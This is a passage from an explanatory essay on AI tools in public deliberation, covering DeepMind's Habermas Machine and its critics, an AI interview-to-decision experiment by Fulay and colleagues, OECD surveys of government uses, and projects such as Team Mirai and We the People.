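The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worry that people rated the process well because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of how the designers made choices such as the ranking method. In the example of the two statements with different averages, each statement wins under one reasonable rule, so a resident who thinks "the computer found the fairest statement" has missed that people at DeepMind chose the rule.

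Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, adds that people who believe a statement is neutral may examine it less closely. He also suggests that people may judge a machine's statement differently from an identical one by a human mediator. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so the approval ratings may partly reflect what they think of machines. Researchers could test this by attributing the same statement to a machine for some people and to a human mediator for others. Vuk and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that labelling their bot as AI made little difference, but people need less trust in a bot that raises one argument than in one that speaks for a whole group.

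The machine's name may also have made it seem more authoritative. Jürgen Habermas had not approved it and publicly distanced himself from the project in April 2025, as the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports. He said the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for future projects.

In their later assessment, Tessler and colleagues agree that an opaque system can undermine the legitimacy of its results. They propose explaining the procedure to participants and showing them their own predicted rankings, so that they can correct mistakes. The carer could then see and correct a prediction that she would accept an hour's delay before the council deletes its records. A human mediator could also edit the machine's first drafts. The researchers are at least as worried that people will reject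 a fair result because an algorithm produced it.

### Agreeing without meeting

People who use the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. Sætra doubts that this counts as deliberation, because people learn what others value partly through friction and emotion. He also points out that the study measured whether participants endorsed the texts, but not whether they came to respect or trust each other. The parent and the home worker could approve the same paragraph and still think poorly of each other.

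Palomo Hernández similarly objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. The public didn't choose the questions either. A language model generated them, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it means the results come from disagreements that strangers could discuss politely.

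The researchers accept part of this, writing that digital deliberation may struggle to build the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people may need to carry out a policy after agreeing to it. They reply that privacy also has advantages, since nobody has to defend an unpopular view in front of a confident speaker. In their surveys, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling pressured to adopt one. The researchers also point out that meetings leave people out. If a town can fit 50 residents into a hall but the decision affects 20,000, it has to weigh what the 50 gain from meeting against what the others lose.

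In their view, whether agreement needs personal contact is an open empirical question. The first step would be to ask participants how they feel about their opponents before and after using the machine. The two kinds of mediation could also be combined, with residents first commenting privately on a group statement and then discussing it face to face.

### Statements that hide the conflict

In the example of the five residents, a vague draft could replace the "near schools" one, saying that the council should balance traffic control with residents' rights. The parent would still prefer cameras on every street and the carer would still prefer humps, but each might rank the vague draft second. If the night worker liked it best, it would win with the same votes as the "near schools" draft.

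A system that selects for endorsement will tend to favour such statements unless another criterion counts against them. The Habermas Machine is partly protected because it was also trained on people's ratings of quality, and outside readers found its statements more informative than the human mediators'. Those results come from groups of about five. The researchers have warned that statements for large groups could be bland, and they suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements in stages. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage and see where a concern had been dropped. But the carer's concern would have to be kept through three rounds of summarising, and nobody has yet shown that it would be.

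Their more basic reply is that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. People can accept a statement as a basis for further discussion without believing all of it. A good statement might be that the group agrees traffic endangers children but disagrees about whether the council may keep records. This would help the town more than the vague version because the council would know what to negotiate about. However, the experiments mostly rewarded statements for how many people liked them. A town could also check which of the options being considered each draft would rule out, and send back any draft that rules out none.

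### When the result matters

The participants in these experiments had little reason to cheat because their statements had no consequences. If the council planned to act on the outcome, opponents of the cameras could agree to overstate their objections to shift the drafts toward their position. Counting rankings limits what they gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they can still misdescribe what they want. Tessler and colleagues say that people might learn to manipulate the machine after using it repeatedly, and call for tests in which researchers try to do so.

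The machine also doesn't check facts. If three members of a group believe that the council will sell its records to insurers, the statement may include that claim in clear, even-handed prose.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that deliberative uses of AI tend to ignore the organised groups that compete for power in politics. Unlike five strangers with mild opinions about the voting age, the company that sells the cameras and the residents' association that opposes them have interests to defend, and neither has agreed to accept a statement just because it was most people's second choice.

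The researchers don't claim to know whether people would still take part in good faith when the stakes are real, or whether trust in the machine could survive a political fight. As an early sign that the approach can be useful outside the laboratory, they cite work on a similar tool that drafts notes for X's Community Notes, where users add context to misleading posts. They want the machine to make proposals that people can reject, not binding policy.

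## Using the interviews in collective decisions

After the town has interviewed 300 residents about the cameras, the council still has to make a decision. Councillors are unlikely to read 300 transcripts, so a person or a program has to shorten them, and anything left out can't influence the vote. Some residents won't get the decision they wanted, and the council also needs them to accept it.

### From transcripts to a decision

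In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a system that covers every step from interview to decision. An AI interviewer talked with people by voice for 45 minutes, first about their lives and then about three policies on work. It asked about their opinions and their experiences, such as whether immigration rules had ever affected them, or someone close to them, at work.

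For each policy proposal, GPT-4.1 picked two passages from each person's transcript, predicted the person's support from 0 to 100, and scored the passages for depth and relevance. The system then showed everyone on a chart as a small figure with a pseudonym. Figures further to the right had higher predicted support, and figures higher up had more relevant experience. A dashed line marked the average support. Viewers could click on a figure to read a short biography and hear the passages in the person's own voice, and they could dispute where their own figure was placed. Before seeing the decision, they had to open three profiles: one with low support, one with medium and one with high.

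A minority view can get lost at every step. The system doesn't sort passages into themes, so a council that wants a written report would need to sort them.

| Step | What the software does | How a minority view can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting passages | Picks two per person and favours experience over opinion | The home worker objects to the log on principle and has no story to tell |
| Sorting into themes | Groups similar passages from all the interviews | The carer's worry about her patients ends up under "privacy", along with the home worker's |
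| Estimating support | Turns each transcript into a number | The carer and the night worker both become a 10 |
| Choosing profiles | Features one person from each third of the scale | The night worker takes the only place for opponents |
| Reporting the result | Gives the average and the majority decision | The opponents' reasons disappear |

Viewers had to open at least three profiles, and on average they opened only about four. At that rate, most residents of a town with 300 interviews would hear very few of the other interviews.

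The predictions put people on the correct side of a proposal 82% of the time. Errors on the two sides partly cancel out, but if they all run in one direction they can reverse a result. If 59 of 100 residents oppose the cameras and the model misclassifies 18 of them as supporters, the chart will show 59 supporters. Fulay and colleagues used predictions partly to see how people would react to them, but the interviewees had already stated their positions in a survey. A town could show those answers instead.

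### An experiment in which everyone lost

Fulay and colleagues tested the system with 181 Americans, who voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants. Ninety had done the interview about a week earlier and 91 had not. After voting, roughly half of each group explored the chart. The rest went straight to a page with the majority vote, the outcome and a brief justification.

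The outcome always went against the participant. The researchers selected which profiles each person saw so that the chart matched this outcome. Someone who supported the $30 wage, for example, saw a crowd that mostly opposed it.

The table gives the effect of the chart in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they had learned about the topics | 0.93 | < 0.001 |
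| Understood how the decision came about | 0.77 | < 0.001 |
| Trusted the decision | 0.71 | < 0.001 |
| Were willing to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Thought their own view had shifted | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Felt their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Changed their support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

People who saw the chart also thought the other participants were more rational and more worthy of respect. They did not become significantly more curious about them or more willing to talk to them.

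These effects are smaller for people who had done the interview. The figures in the table apply only to people who had not, because the statistical model has a separate term for having both the interview and the chart. For those who had done the interview, the estimated gain in trust falls from 0.71 to about 0.18, and the gain in learning from 0.93 to about 0.21. With fewer than 50 people in each group, gains that small could easily be due to chance. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and took defeat harder. The two sets of people may also have differed from the start, because the researchers recruited those without an interview separately. If the pattern is real, the chart would most help residents who never gave an interview, who would be the large majority in most towns.

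The comparison group received very little information, which probably makes the chart look more effective. One member of that group called the process "so impersonal", and some wondered whether the other participants existed. A printed breakdown of the vote with a few quotations might have raised trust just as much. The researchers acknowledge they can't separate the effects of the voices, the biographies and the chart itself. They also asked about trust soon after a simulated decision that nobody had to obey.

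### Accepting a decision without agreeing with it

Political scientists call it losers' consent when the losing side is willing to accept a result as legitimate. The home worker might think the cameras are a mistake and campaign to remove them, but still pay his fines and accept that the council had the right to decide. He would agree with the decision only if he came to think the cameras were a good idea. In the experiment, the chart raised trust in the decisions without measurably changing support for the policies. Almost every vote has a losing side, so a town can't wait for everyone to agree and much more often needs the losers to accept the result.

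But acceptance is only desirable if the process deserves it, and participants in this experiment trusted a result that the researchers had fixed in advance. One participant interviewed afterwards had suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had chosen them to produce the percentages. This was a reasonable design for studying how people react to losing. However, a council could also use real voices to make a false majority believable, so someone independent should check that the profiles on display match the full set of interviews.

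Participants wanted more than a vote count. One complained that "because the majority supported it" is not a reason, since majority support doesn't show whether a policy would be good for business. Others asked for a way to revise a proposal or vote again.

### What governments mostly use AI for

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 uses of AI in public participation in 22 countries. Most are one-off projects, and local governments lead most of the activity. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that collaborated on the study, published a short version under the same title (2026) that counts the cases by type. Fifteen use AI to sort and summarise what people have written, nine are virtual assistants, and eight are translation tools. Six other types, including moderation and facilitation, have two to four cases each.

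The study doesn't count AI interviewers because interviewing is not one of its nine types. The virtual assistants it describes mostly answer residents' questions instead of asking about their views. Bogotá's chatbot Chatico also accepts reports of corruption, but this is closer to a complaints form than an interview. AI interviewing may be more common than these cases suggest, since they come from desk research and the OECD does not claim that they represent all uses.

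Using AI to sort comments can save a lot of time. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes an initial trial in which a tool for British planning officers cut the analysis of consultation responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. In tests described in the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, Consult, a similar tool from the UK government's AI unit, identified themes well but had difficulty detecting when one was missing. The analysts also wanted more control over some of the steps.

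Comment sorting is also limited to what people write. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that about 10% of residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, gave their views in an online survey that lasted roughly a month, and that an AI tool turned their responses into a policy report. Software of this kind could not have asked the carer why if she had written only that the cameras would be a nightmare.

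### Three projects outside the laboratory

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party led by Takahiro Anno, has used an AI interviewer on a much larger scale than the academic studies. The party chooses a topic and posts an invitation on social media. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports that people had done more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics by 7 December 2025. The interviews took about 5,000 hours, or roughly 37 minutes each. Nearly a third of that time went to a bill to shrink the Diet, Japan's parliament. People who respond to a party's invitation are unlikely to be typical voters. Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026) describes how the party used public suggestions in its tax policy, but that doesn't show whether the interviews about the Diet bill changed the party's position.

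Washington, D.C. has used deliberation.io since July 2025 to ask how much the city government should support AI innovation. Participants answer anonymously, vote on each other's comments and respond to follow-up questions. The city doesn't check where they live, partly because it also wants to hear from commuters. An MIT researcher told the news site StateScoop that most participants were residents or employees of the city. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reported four months in that officials said the platform had helped them understand residents' views, but that they were still collecting answers and had set no end date. The project's announcement, the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program*, promises an analysis and a report when the pilot ends.

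The third project, We the People, is closer to a very large focus group. The pollster Scott Rasmussen's Napolitan Institute and Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, asked more than 2,400 Americans from every congressional district about freedom and equality. Participants wrote answers in their own words and responded to each other. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains that they also voted on propositions AI had generated from the conversations. The share of participants who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40% to 68%, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* The institute turned the results into a "declaration" of 27 shared ideals. In Power 107's *AI polling*, Rasmussen concludes that the United States is not as polarized as it can appear. The declaration is poor evidence for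 this, because it lists the ideals people share and gives little indication of what they would do when freedom and equality conflict.

The results publicised for these projects cover participation and satisfaction, but include no before-and-after measures of issue polarization, the partisan gap or affective polarization. An experiment led by Ryan Kennedy, summarised by IDEA (2025), a democracy institute at Ohio State University, gives some reason to measure these. AI interviews produced much richer data than fixed surveys, but explaining their reasoning to the AI slightly polarized participants' opinions. A party that runs thousands of interviews could polarize people in the same way without noticing.

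### Who stays away

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* that people are less willing to join a deliberation when AI helps to run it, an effect they call the AI penalty. In February 2025, they showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising contributions, translating or checking facts. Each person read six descriptions, three of tasks done by AI and three of tasks done by people, and said how interested they would be in taking part in the deliberation.

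Interest was 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower when AI performed the task. People also expected the deliberation to be worse, by 0.29 points (0.22 standard deviations). The average differences are small, but they depend heavily on what someone thinks of AI. According to the published estimates, interest falls by about 0.56 points for someone whose concern about AI's risks is two points above average, but by only 0.04 for someone two points below average. People who see few benefits in AI, or who don't think it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour, were also more reluctant.

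An exploratory comparison of tasks suggests that people particularly dislike AI summarising contributions, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions. These are the tasks researchers and governments most want to use AI for. People had no such objection to AI checking facts.

The respondents were reacting to descriptions of the tools and might have felt differently after trying them. People who used the Habermas Machine generally rated it well. But residents have to decide whether to take part before trying the tools, so their reactions to a description still matter. None of the tasks was an AI interview, which could put off more or fewer people than these tasks did.

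In the town, reluctance to use the chatbot could bias the result. The home worker doesn't want the council to record his trips, and he may not want its chatbot to record his opinions either. If people like him stay away, the transcripts will make the cameras look more popular than they are. The town could offer a human interviewer or a paper form to anyone who prefers one. Bertelsmann Stiftung recommends keeping such alternatives and suggests paying for them with the money that AI saves.

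### Who answers for the result?

A councillor who votes for the cameras because they read in a summary that most residents wanted them is still responsible for that vote. But if the summary was wrong, the councillor can blame the staff, the staff can blame the software, and the software company can say it never recommended anything. Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that people become less accepting when they deal with the government through AI and no human is clearly responsible. It advises governments to publish where they use algorithms, how these affect the process and how people can object.

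The participants in Fulay and colleagues' interviews took a similar view. They were comfortable with AI collecting and summarising opinions, but not with it making the final decision, and one feared that it might "change my words". The town could have a named official sign the report and link every claim in it to the passages that support it. It could also show residents a draft before the council votes, since the carer would notice that her patients were missing even if the software did not.

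A more basic objection is that the council might ignore even a perfect summary. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) draws on nearly two decades of helping local governments consult the public. In Gordon's experience, they readily hold meetings and collect data but are not inclined to use it, because holding a meeting brings political benefits and analysing the answers brings few. In a 2023 survey cited in the OECD's chapter, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD concludes that technology can't repair this disconnect between consultation and policy.

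With faster analysis, a council can no longer use a lack of staff as an excuse for not reading the responses. But faster analysis also makes it easier to consult people for show. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people who did the interview felt more heard by 0.51 standard deviations, even though nothing they said could affect the outcome. A council therefore can't cite residents' feeling heard as proof that it listened.

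A record of what changed would be better proof. Before the interviews, the council could say which parts of the camera law could still change, such as the fines, the locations and how long it keeps camera records. Afterwards, it could list the main concerns and, next to each, what it had changed or why it had refused. If the council still planned to keep the camera records for a year, the carer would at least have the reason in writing and could challenge it.
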